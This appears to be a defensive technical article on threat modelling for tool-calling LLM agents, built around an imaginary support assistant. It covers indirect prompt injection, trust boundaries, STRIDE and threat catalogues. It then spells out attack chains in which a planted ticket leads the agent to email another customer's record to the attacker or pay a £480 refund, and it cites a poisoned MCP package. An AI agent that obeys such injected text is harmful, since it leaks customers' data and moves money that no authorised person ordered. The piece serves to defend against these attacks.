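# Threat modelling for LLM agents that retrieve documents and call tools: attack chains and authorisation denials

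## How a retrieved document can cause an agent to act

A large language model (LLM) takes text as input and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent combines an LLM with software that runs it in a loop. The software passes text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as sending an email or looking up a record. Many agents also search a collection of documents and add what they find to the model's input before acting.

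When an agent both retrieves documents and calls tools, someone who can write a document the agent will read can put instructions in it, and the model may then propose an action that no authorised person has ordered. Threat modelling means examining a system for such security problems, ideally before an attacker finds them, and deciding what to do about them.

### A support assistant

Take an imaginary firm whose support staff work with an agent. The agent has four tools, which are functions that the software around the model can run:

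- `search_docs` searches the firm's document collection, or corpus. The corpus holds the staff wiki and the tickets that customers send in.
- `read_customer` returns a customer's record.
- `send_email` sends a message.
- `issue_refund` pays money back to a customer.

Staff may refund up to £50 and may email only the person who opened the ticket. The assistant works for the staff, so both rules also apply to it. Anyone outside the firm can open a ticket, so a single search can return a page by a colleague next to a paragraph by a stranger.

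This set-up is ordinary. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists reading a user's account details and issuing refunds among its first examples of tools.

### The agent loop

Suppose a staff member asks the assistant what the firm offers customers whose parcels arrive late.

1. The software builds the model's input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the four tools, and the staff member's request.
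2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. Here it is `search_docs` with a query about late parcels.
3. The software runs the search. In the usual design, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, describe, a retriever turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored passages whose numbers lie closest, and returns their text.
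4. The software adds those passages to the input and runs the model again on the whole of it: system prompt, tool descriptions, request, first tool call and search results.
5. The model writes an answer or proposes another call, perhaps `read_customer`. The software runs that call too and returns its result in the same way. The loop normally ends when the model produces an answer with no call in it.

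Some systems search before the model first runs, using the user's own words as the query. The retrieved text also ends up in the model's context.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a request, and other code acts on it. An authorisation check between the request and its execution can allow the call, refuse it or hold it for a person's approval. The firm deploying the agent does not always control the point where this check would run. For example, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a customer's application usually sees such a call only after it has finished. A model can also propose several calls in one output, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will.

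Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting LLM applications to outside data sources and tools. Its specification leaves consent and access control to the developers who use it. Downloads of MCP's development kits had passed 400 million a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### One channel for instructions and data

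By step 4 the model's input contains text by the developer, the staff member, whoever wrote the wiki page and whoever opened the ticket. Only the developer and the staff member should be telling the assistant what to do. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how the software joins all of this text into one sequence of tokens. Short markers show where the system prompt, the request and each tool result begin, but the model's architecture does not otherwise separate them. The model runs the same computation on a sentence from a ticket as on a sentence from the system prompt.

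*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, attributes the vulnerability to this missing separation, because text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one. Developers train models to respect the markers. Trained models tend to do so, but not always, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites attacks that succeeded despite the training. Tool descriptions are part of the same sequence, so a firm that connects to other people's tools is also exposed to attacks through those descriptions. The Model Context Protocol specification tells developers to treat a description as untrusted unless it comes from a server they trust.

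SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types database code into a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so the database engine never reads a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that LLMs offer no basis for a similar fix. A model does not distinguish commands from values; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He lists measures that make an attack harder, such as marking outside content as data, but thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have as thorough a fix.

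Operating systems can separate memory for data from memory for runnable code, so that the machine will not execute data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds no widely adopted equivalent for LLMs and concludes that a secure agent needs enforcement from outside the model.

Researchers do not yet know whether they can build a real separation between instructions and data inside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even a perfect separation would leave a gap, because hostile data can reach a tool's arguments without containing any instruction. An agent that copies a bank account number from a forged invoice into a payment sends money to the forger without following any instruction in the invoice.

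### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the user writes text meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text in a web page, an email or a file, and software later feeds it to the model while the model is working for someone else. The attacker needs no access to the conversation.

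Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user. The team built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, gave it tools to search, to read and send email, and to look up addresses, and fed it prepared content. In one demonstration, the model processed an incoming email containing the injected text, then read the address book and sent the text to other people. The team also found that prompts that made Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, end the session when a user typed them were not blocked when they arrived in retrieved content.

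These were qualitative demonstrations on 2023 models. In the team's code completion tests, the injections were much less effective inside a larger application. The work shows that retrieved text can cause a tool call, but defenders need other evidence to know how often this happens with a current model.

For the support assistant, the relevant form of indirect injection is document injection, in which someone places text in material the agent will retrieve, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve their CV. That system has no tools, so the damage is limited to a bad score, which the recruiter may not notice. He writes that once a model can call tools, the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

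A tool call caused by an injected document looks like any other. It has a function name and arguments, and neither shows which sentence in the input led to the call. The receiving software treats it as a request from the assistant, a program it is meant to serve.

### The confused deputy

This pattern is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler collected statistics on its own use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in the system directory that held the statistics file. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output.

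The company's billing file was also in that system directory. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system allowed it to open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had one authority from the user who ran it and another from the company. Hardy argues that it had no way to keep the two apart or to specify which one to use for a given write. He notes that a rule against writing to the billing file would leave every other sensitive file exposed, and a rule against writing to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which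 are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, users can pass the compiler only rights they already have.

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to do something for them that it has the authority to do and they don't. The support assistant fits this description because it can use the refund and email tools, and it reads text from people who have no right to use either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful injection as untrusted content borrowing the human user's authority.

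David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable" deputy. Hardy's compiler could be rewritten to name the authority behind each write, but no one can rewrite a model so that it reliably keeps a ticket's text apart from a staff member's request. David C therefore wants designers to put most of their effort into the software around the model, including which tools it offers and on what terms.

### Authentication and authorisation

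Tymshare's operating system correctly identified the program asking to open the file, but let it do something on the user's behalf that it should not have been able to do. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes the identity of a person, program or server, from authorisation, which determines whether a particular action is allowed, given the policy in force and what the responsible person delegated.

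Suppose the support assistant calls `issue_refund` for £80. The payment system can confirm from the assistant's credentials that the call came from the assistant, so authentication succeeds. The call is still unauthorised, because staff may refund at most £50. A £30 refund that no staff member requested is a harder case, because it is under the limit and the two written rules alone would allow it. Surapani and colleagues would ask whose authority the call uses and for what task, and by that test the £30 refund is also unauthorised.

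### What a threat model asks

The Threat Modeling Manifesto defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. A threat model is the record of that analysis. A team that makes one asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did enough.

For the support assistant, an answer to "what is the firm building?" would cover the four tools, the mixed corpus, the two rules and the fact that strangers can open tickets. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, prefers to ask what a team is "working on", because "building" suggests that the team must analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change. He also wants a team to state its perspective. The team that runs the assistant and the team that runs the payment system will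 find different problems, and each can best deal with its own.

A threat model should describe what can go wrong specifically enough for the firm to act on it. The term "prompt injection" names a cause but not the damage. An attack chain lists the steps from a planted document to a harmful effect and ties each one to a tool, which gives the firm specific steps to block. According to Shostack, a team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. For instance, the firm could take customer tickets out of the corpus and accept that the assistant will be less useful.

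Teams find the last question hardest to answer with evidence. The Threat Modeling Manifesto phrases it as whether the job was "good enough". Shostack, who co-wrote the Manifesto, keeps his own earlier wording, whether it was a good job, because he considers "good enough" hard to assess over the long run. He suggests watching whether security tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems over time. An agent with an authorisation check also produces evidence through its denials, the recorded refusals of calls that the model proposed. David C recommends logging tool calls and responding to the ones that fail, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right and the early failures may show up in the log.

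## Building the threat model: assets, adversaries, trust boundaries and tools

Shostack's first question is what the team is working on. To answer it, the firm needs a diagram of the assistant that shows where text comes from and where it can go. The firm can then mark where trust changes, list what is worth protecting and who might attack it, record its assumptions, and review the tools one at a time.

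### The data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram shows how information moves through a system. The basic version, as Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, describe it, has four kinds of element. For the support assistant they are:

- external entities, meaning people and systems outside the one under analysis: staff members, customers, the payment company, and the mail servers that receive the assistant's messages
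- processes: the indexer that adds tickets and wiki pages to the corpus, the search service, the agent software, the model, the authorisation check, and the services behind the other three tools
- data stores: the corpus, the customer records and the log of tool calls
- data flows, the arrows that connect all of these

Ticket text goes from a customer into the corpus, and `search_docs` later retrieves it into the model's input. Customer records reach the model through `read_customer`. The model's proposed calls go to the agent software, which submits them to the authorisation check. Approved calls go on to the mail and payment services, whose replies return to the model's input.

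The search results are better drawn as separate arrows for the wiki and the tickets, because different people write the two sources.

### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary lies wherever data or requests pass between parts that the firm trusts to different degrees. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, list the usual ones. They include the passage from outside content to the model's context, from retrieval to the agent, from stored memory to a new session, from the agent to its tools, and from one agent to another. The support assistant works alone and keeps no memory between sessions, so its diagram needs these five:

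1. from the customer to the corpus, when the firm saves a ticket
2. from the search results to the model's input
3. from the customer's record to the model's input, because customers can edit the delivery notes on their own record
4. from the model to the agent software, when the model proposes a call
5. from the agent software to the mail and payment services, where a call takes effect outside the firm

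The fourth is easy to overlook because the firm chose the model and may think of it as part of its own software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before anything runs.

A ticket may cross the first boundary weeks before it crosses the second. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that text inserted by attackers often takes effect at a different time and place. If the firm screens tickets only on arrival, it has to judge them without knowing what the assistant will be doing when it retrieves them.

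In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew eight trust boundaries for a healthcare agent and assumed that data flows inside each one were secure. That assumption is reliable only if the boundaries are drawn well. The support assistant's corpus is stored on the firm's own servers, so a team might draw one boundary around the servers and trust everything inside, including tickets written by strangers. An agent's trust boundaries have to depend on who wrote the text, regardless of where the firm stores it.

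### Assets and adversaries

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list sensitive data, credentials, the infrastructure the agent runs on and the integrity of the agent's behaviour as assets. They also want reviewers to be able to trust the logs. For the support assistant, the assets are customers' records, the money available for refunds, the firm's name on outgoing email, the assistant's credentials, the wiki and the log of tool calls. The log is an asset because the firm will use it to detect attacks in progress, and someone who can alter it can hide an attack.

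What an adversary can do to an agent depends largely on which text they can write. The same two authors describe several classes of adversary, which translate to the support assistant like this:

- A customer, or anyone who opens a ticket, can write tickets and the delivery notes on their own record. They cannot write the staff member's request, the wiki or the system prompt.
- A staff member can write requests and edit the wiki.
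- A developer at the firm can change the system prompt, the tools and the authorisation check.
- A supplier can change the code or tool descriptions that the assistant depends on. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) gives the example of postmark-mcp, a Model Context Protocol package whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that stole data.
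- Someone who breaks into the payment company or a mail provider can write the replies that those services return.

The customer who plants text and the staff member who misuses the assistant need separate entries, because the customer has no authority over refunds and has to use the staff member's, while the staff member already has some and wants more. Without planting any document, the staff member might ask for an £80 refund, hoping that the assistant's account with the payment company has no £50 limit.

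Misuse by the user matters only where the user and the operator are different people. The operator is whoever runs the agent and owns the authority it acts with. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, where it has all the privileges of the person who launched it. A user who tells it to delete their files could have deleted them directly, so a threat model of OpenClaw need not treat the user as an adversary. The support assistant belongs to the firm, but its users are employees with limited permissions, so the firm's threat model has to include them as potential adversaries.

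A local agent gains users who lack its owner's rights if the owner connects it to a messaging app and lets it answer other people. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent with such an interface must check who is asking before it acts.

### What the firm takes on trust

A system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. For an LLM agent, Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights, the system prompt, the code that runs tools and enforces limits on them, the storage for credentials, and the indexing pipeline and stores for an organisation's own documents. They exclude user input, outside content and tool output.

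That list needs two qualifications for the support assistant. Trusting the model's weights means assuming that nobody has tampered with them, but the firm still has to check what the model proposes. The firm can also trust the indexer to store each document faithfully and record who wrote it, but it can't trust the documents themselves, because the corpus contains tickets.

The firm can trust that only its developers edit the system prompt, but should not rely on the prompt to enforce the refund limit. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover system prompts and tool descriptions, to keep secrets out of them, and never to make them the only control on authorisation. The £50 limit therefore belongs in the authorisation check, even if the system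 prompt mentions it too.

### The tool inventory

The inventory records what each tool could contribute to an attack. A source tool can return text that an attacker wrote, and a sink tool can cause harm when the agent calls it. Suppose the firm has given the assistant its own account for each service, and that `send_email` returns whatever the receiving mail server replies.

| Tool | Who can influence its output | What it reads | What it changes | Whose credentials it uses | Can the firm undo the effect? | Source, sink or both |
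|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_docs` | Customers, through tickets; staff, through the wiki | The whole corpus | Nothing | The assistant's search account | Nothing to undo | Source |
| `read_customer` | The customer, through delivery notes; staff | Any customer's record | Nothing | The assistant's account on the records system | Nothing to undo | Source |
| `send_email` | Whoever runs the receiving mail server | Only its own arguments | Sends a message outside the firm | The support mailbox | No | Both |
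| `issue_refund` | The payment company, which returns an amount and a reference number | The customer's payment details | Moves money to the customer | The assistant's account with the payment company | Only if the customer pays it back | Sink |

No tool uses the staff member's credentials. The payment company sees a request from the assistant and cannot tell which employee, if any, it was for. The assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, which opened the billing file with its own permissions instead of the user's.

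The table also shows that `read_customer` can fetch any record, although a staff member answering one ticket usually needs only one. This weakens the rule that email may go only to the person who opened the ticket. The rule prevents the assistant from emailing an attacker whose text turns up while a staff member is working on somebody else's ticket. But if the ticket is the attacker's own, the attacker is the permitted recipient, and the assistant could email them another customer's record without breaking the rule.

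Help Net Security describes a quick test for this exposure from Simon Willison, a software developer. An agent is open to data theft through a single injected prompt if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The support assistant has all three, through `read_customer`, `search_docs` and `send_email`. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" turns the test into a design rule. Under it, an agent may have any two of the properties without human approval but needs a person in the loop if it has all three. The firm could comply by having someone approve each email.

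Willison's test is about data theft, so the firm should not rely on it alone. An assistant that could neither read private data nor send email would pass, but a planted ticket might still cause a refund.

### STRIDE on the support assistant

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat, developed at Microsoft. An analyst goes through the diagram and considers which of the six could affect each element. Applied to the support assistant, it turns up threats such as these:

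- Spoofing, or pretending to be someone else. A stranger opens a ticket in a customer's name and receives the reply.
- Tampering, or altering data without permission. Someone with a stolen staff password rewrites the wiki page on refunds.
- Repudiation, or denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. A staff member says they never requested a refund, and the payment company's records show only the assistant's account.
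- Information disclosure. One customer's record ends up in an email to another customer.
- Denial of service. Someone submits thousands of long tickets, which crowd the wiki out of the search results.
- Elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one should not have. An employee obtains an £80 refund through the assistant's account.

All of these belong in the threat model. The planted ticket is harder to find this way. The customer opens it in their own name, so there is no spoofing. The firm lets customers write what they like in a ticket, so they have not altered anything without permission. The resulting call comes from the real assistant, and at £30 it is under the limit. An analyst who knows about prompt injection can file the outcome under elevation of privilege, because the customer has gained the use of the refund tool. The six categories give other analysts little help, since none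 of them suggests that the content of a document could change what the model does next.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found this gap in a real system. They worked with a company whose software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports, using an LLM for some of the steps. The system's diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. They applied three published threat modelling methods to the parts that used an LLM and compared the results with OWASP's ten risks for LLM applications.

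Using the STRIDE-based method, the researchers did not identify prompt injection in any of the four processes they examined. They identified it in all four with the other two methods, which drew on lists of attacks specific to AI. This comparison may overstate the difference, because the STRIDE-based method does include evasion attacks, in which someone crafts an input to change a model's behaviour, and the researchers mapped threats to OWASP's categories only when the match was clear.

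None of the three methods identified excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. This is a serious omission for a tool-calling agent, and the tool inventory partly makes up for it. The table shows one example, the unlimited reach of `read_customer`.

### Extending STRIDE to agents

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false or hostile material in what the agent remembers or reads), unsafe tool calls and interference with the model's reasoning. On the support assistant's diagram, this category would give an analyst a reason to write "prompt injection" next to the model and "unsafe tool call" next to `issue_refund`. The analyst would still have to work out for themselves that ticket text can get from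 the model to `issue_refund`.

ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several vision models read the diagram and propose threats, and a separate reasoning model combines their proposals. The team trained the vision models on about 1,200 synthetic examples. Before training, one of them found only prompt injection in a sample diagram, but afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls. ASTRIDE claims a significant improvement in accuracy but gives no accuracy figure. Its evaluation consists of a few sample outputs and training curves, which it says show signs of overfitting. The automation is therefore unproven, though the extra category is a useful reminder for a human analyst.

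Zhang and colleagues show that a team can also fit prompt injection into the original six categories. Their audit concerned OpenClaw's source code, the software around the model. They drew a data-flow diagram and found three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools, and where the agent connects to the network. At each one they asked:

1. What data controlled by an attacker crosses here?
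2. What privileged operation can follow?
3. Which component handles the transition?

They then split tampering into untrusted text that gets into the prompt or the agent's memory, and untrusted data that steers a tool. An auditor would read different code to look for each.

The three questions have clear answers for the support assistant at the boundary between the search results and the model's input. The attacker controls the passages from tickets, the privileged operation is issuing a refund or sending an email, and the components to inspect are the code that assembles the input and the authorisation check.

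Zhang and colleagues left out most denial of service threats because they appear only when the software runs. They also left out repudiation because audit logging was not their subject. A firm that plans to learn from authorisation denials should include repudiation in its threat model, since it will need a log of who requested what.

To test their categories, the team wrote rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that scan source code for weaknesses. They based the rules on 229 published OpenClaw security advisories and ran them once on 217 later ones. The share of later advisories detected rose from 21.7% to 66.8% with Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% with CodeQL. This measure is generous, because it counted a detection whenever a program flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed. When the team ran the rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the findings by hand,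 only 6 were real problems. The rules can direct a reviewer to code worth reading, but most of the findings will be false alarms.

The most common weakness in the 446 advisories was authorisation bypass, with 77 cases. An authorisation check is also code and can contain flaws that allow unauthorised access, so the firm should draw it as a process in the diagram and analyse it like the other processes.

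### What practitioners find hard

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite research which concluded that STRIDE is relatively slow to apply and that analysts using it tend to overlook threats. Another study they cite suggests that written descriptions of a system and its threats are sometimes more useful than the diagram for checking whether an analysis is complete. A firm could therefore keep a short written account of how the assistant works alongside its diagram.

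They also surveyed seven developers at the company whose system they analysed. The developers rated the only method with its own software highest on every measure, including the effort that regular use would take. They said they would need templates or checklists, short training sessions, a clear owner for the work and a link to their existing task tracker. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have caught data leakage through cloud services on its own.

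The survey covered seven people at one company, who read a report of the results but did not apply the methods themselves. Their answers show what developers expect to find hard, which may differ from what they would struggle with after a year of use. Their wish for templates is easy to meet, because the columns of the tool inventory can serve as one. The firm can require a new row before anyone connects another tool.

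### Catalogues of threats

A team can check its model against published lists of threats to agents. OWASP, MITRE and the developers of MCP-38 each catalogue something different.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces OWASP's list of ten categories of risk for agents: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers with contributing.

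OWASP also has an older list for LLM applications, which it updated in 2026. According to the project leads quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), a risk moves to the agentic list once the model has tools to call. OWASP based 75% of the 2026 ranking on a vote by practitioners and 25% on data on 6,639 incidents. Prompt injection came first even though the incident databases contain few cases of it. OWASP attributes the low count to organisations working hard to block prompt injection, so that fewer attacks succeed. Unnoticed or unreported attacks could also explain it.

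OWASP's ten agentic categories overlap. Help Net Security reports that OWASP maps prompt injection to six of them. A planted ticket that causes a refund would fit goal hijack, tool misuse and privilege abuse, so a firm that counted its threats by category could count it three times.

ATLAS, a catalogue from the American research non-profit MITRE, groups attackers' techniques by purpose and includes case studies. The techniques for agents in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". Zenity, a security company that worked on them with MITRE, explains that in the exfiltration technique an attacker prompts the agent to call a tool that can write or send data, and to put the stolen data in the tool's arguments. For the support assistant, that tool would be `send_email`. MITRE (2026) has used ATLAS to map incidents involving OpenClaw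 and identify the techniques that attackers depend on, which are good places for a defender to add controls.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) catalogue 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol in *MCP-38*. They went through the protocol's specification, considered what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each layer, and kept only threats that someone had demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use. They grouped the threats by the kind of remedy each one needs and mapped each to STRIDE and both OWASP lists, so a team can move between these classifications.

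Shen and colleagues argue that broader lists are too coarse for engineers. For example, a "rug pull", in which a server behaves well until a firm has approved it and then changes its tools, falls under several OWASP categories but matches none of them exactly. They make a similar complaint about MITRE, but they reviewed its ATT&CK catalogue, which covers conventional intrusions, and not ATLAS, which includes techniques for agents.

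The firm can use a catalogue to find threats it forgot, but a catalogue doesn't describe the firm's own system. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that threats are too vague to rank until an analyst writes down what must be true for an attack to start, how it proceeds and what harm results. In their healthcare example, they make "an attacker injects a prompt through an external source" more specific by stating that the system uses outside material without cleaning it, that an attacker hides an instruction in that material, and that the model then recommends a drug the patient should not take.

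Suppose two firms run the same support assistant, but one keeps tickets out of the corpus. The catalogue entries are identical for both. At the firm that excludes tickets, a stranger's text cannot reach the model through `search_docs`, but it can still reach it through the delivery notes that `read_customer` returns. The firm would find that route in its own tool inventory.

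## Writing an attack chain that names its tools

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five general attack paths for agents, one of which runs from outside content through the model to a tool. A planted ticket that triggers a refund and one that triggers an email both follow this path, but the firm would stop them in different places. The refund tool takes an amount, which the firm can cap, while the email tool takes a recipient and free text. An attack chain names each tool so that the firm can see which arguments, credentials and log entries to check.

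### The parts of a chain

An attack chain has an entry document, an ordered list of steps and an effect. In symbols, C = (d, (s₁, …, sₙ), e). The entry document d is text that the attacker can write, and the effect e is harm to one of the assets in the threat model. Each step is one tool call with five fields:

- the tool
- the constraint on its arguments, meaning what they must contain for the attack to work
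- the authority the call needs, meaning what someone would have to be entitled to order
- the data carried forward, meaning what later steps use from this one
- the log event that a defender would see

The first step must call a source tool that returns d, and the last must call a sink tool that produces e. Every value a call needs must be available when the model proposes the call. The value can come from the entry document, the user's request or an earlier result, or the model can make it up, as it might a subject line. If an analyst cannot say where a value comes from, the chain is missing a step or does not work.

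A chain is a pattern that many sessions could match. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an execution, which is what an agent did, as a sequence of steps, each with a tool, its arguments and its result. An execution matches a chain if it contains calls that satisfy the chain's steps in the same order, even if other calls come between them. If the authorisation check refuses one of those calls, the match ends there and the log event is a denial.

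An attack chain that specified only tool names would match a lot of legitimate work. Staff often search for the returns policy and then issue a refund, so the chain also has to constrain the tools' arguments to distinguish this from an attack.

The log needs enough detail to show whether data moved from one call to another. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) stores each call's tool name, arguments, response, response length and a hash of the arguments. It links two calls when the later arguments contain the first 50 characters of the earlier response, or any of its first five words that has more than four characters. This test takes little computation, but it would miss a home address halfway down a customer's record. An investigator with the full responses could search for the address, but a log that stores them also holds a copy of every record the assistant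 has read.

### Listing possible chains

The firm can draw a directed graph with one node for each tool and an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output can fill an argument of the second. Every path from a source tool to a sink tool is a candidate chain. The firm would probably miss some of these chains if it wrote down only those that came to mind.

*AgentRaft* (2026), which looks for agents that expose too much data, automatically finds tools that can be chained by comparing the types of their inputs and outputs. It draws an arrow from one tool to another when the output and input types are the same, when one is a subset of the other, or when software can convert the output into the required input. The resulting graph is an over-approximation, so it also contains combinations that would never make sense in practice.

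*Firefly* (2026) is about generating training data for models that call tools, not security, but it shows how dense such a graph becomes. It treats type matching as too coarse, because two text fields may be unrelated, so it uses an LLM to judge each candidate pair from the tools' descriptions. The graph still had about 83,000 arrows, an average of 88 leaving each tool. About 64,000 of them had medium or high confidence. With 88 choices at each step, one source tool leads to about 7,700 sequences of three tools.

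Even a graph this dense leaves out connections that an agent can make. The developer's code determines whether one function's output reaches another in an ordinary program, but an agent adds each result to the model's input, and the model composes its next call from everything there. A customer number from the first search can appear in the fifth call even if the three calls in between didn't involve that customer.

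Text can also change which tool the model calls without supplying any of that tool's arguments. In one of Cai and colleagues' test cases, an agent normally searches the web and then runs code on what it finds. A poisoned search result describes a supposed compliance procedure, and the agent uploads its material to the attacker's server. An analyst should therefore assume that any source tool can influence any later call. The arrows are still useful for working out what data a chain could carry.

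On that assumption, an agent with p source tools, q sink tools and n tools in total has p × q × (1 + n) possible sequences of two or three calls that start at a source and end at a sink. The support assistant has 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 of these sequences. An agent with 50 tools, including 20 sources and 10 sinks, has 10,200.

### Pruning and ranking

*ChainFuzzer* (2026) reduces the number by starting at the sinks. It searches each tool's source code for dangerous operations, such as running a system command or a database query, and keeps the tool only if the caller's input can influence the operation. It then traces which other tools could feed that one, and an LLM filters the results. The input requirement suits attacks that inject code through an argument. However, it could wrongly drop a tool that takes no arguments, such as one that closes every open ticket, even though an attacker could do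 harm just by getting the model to call it.

For the support assistant, the firm can cut the 30 sequences to 8 by hand:

1. Leave out source tools whose output the attacker can't write. A customer with an ordinary email account does not control the mail server's reply, so `send_email` no longer counts as a source. This leaves 20.
2. End each chain at its first sink. If the model issues a refund and then sends an email, the refund is already a complete chain. This leaves 12.
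3. Merge sequences in which the middle call adds nothing. A ticket can already contain the customer number and the amount for a refund, so the four refund sequences with three calls reduce to the two with two calls. This leaves 8.

For some agents, the attack chain should continue past the first sink. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a cross-tool pivot, in which an attacker uses one tool to prepare an attack through another, for example by having code write a file that a file reader later opens. A team whose agent can both run code and read files should keep the longer chain.

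A chain should also be allowed to use the same tool more than once, which many path-finding programs forbid. One of the eight remaining sequences calls `read_customer` twice. The first call returns the attacker's record, where text in the delivery notes leads the model to look up someone else's. The assistant then emails that second record to the attacker.

The firm can rank the eight chains by asking how bad the effect is, whether anyone can undo it, who can write the entry document, and whether the assistant's own accounts already permit every call. Disclosure of a customer's record scores badly on all four. Nobody can recall the email, any stranger can open a ticket, and the assistant's account on the records system can read every customer's record. A chain should stay on the list even if the firm expects the authorisation check to block it, because the firm could be wrong, and it can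 use the chain to work out which denials to look for.

### Chain A: another customer's data

In chain A, the attacker opens a ticket that contains injected text and identifies another customer. A staff member asks the assistant to help answer that ticket. As a result, the attacker receives the other customer's data.

| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | `search_docs` | `read_customer` | `send_email` |
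| Constraint on arguments | The query is close enough to the ticket's text to return it | The customer is not the person who opened the ticket | The recipient is the attacker, and the body contains details from the record |
| Authority needed | To search the corpus, which staff have | To read this customer's record for this task, which nobody has granted | To email the person who opened the ticket, which staff have, and to give them another customer's data, which staff do not |
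| Data carried forward | The injected text and the other customer's number | The other customer's record | None, because the data has left the firm |
| Log event | A search whose results include the ticket | A lookup of a customer with no connection to the ticket | An email whose body repeats details from that lookup |

The search looks normal because a staff member answering a ticket needs to find it. The email goes to a permitted recipient. The lookup is the first event a defender could recognise as wrong, but only if the log records which ticket the staff member was working on.

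The attacker has to know the other customer's number. If they know only a name, the chain needs another search to find the number. If the staff member is working on a ticket that isn't the attacker's, the attacker is no longer a permitted recipient. The firm should record that case as a separate chain, because its last step needs an authority that staff don't have.

### Chain B: a refund of £480

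In chain B, the attacker's ticket leads the assistant to pay the attacker £480. The staff member may be working on any ticket, as long as their question makes `search_docs` return the attacker's ticket.

| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `search_docs` | `issue_refund` |
| Constraint on arguments | The query is close enough to the ticket's text to return it | The customer is the attacker, and the amount is £480 |
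| Authority needed | To search the corpus, which staff have | To refund more than £50, which neither staff nor the assistant has |
| Data carried forward | The attacker's customer number and the amount | None, because the money has left the firm |
| Log event | A search whose results include the ticket | A refund call for £480, with the check's decision and, if the call ran, the payment company's reference number |

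Here a defender can tell from the amount alone that something is wrong. Ten refunds of £48 would cost the firm just as much while keeping each call under the limit. They form a different chain, with a different constraint and ten log events, and a defender would have to add up the amounts to detect it.

Both chains start with the same search, so removing tickets from the corpus would break both, but not the versions that start from delivery notes.

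### EchoLeak

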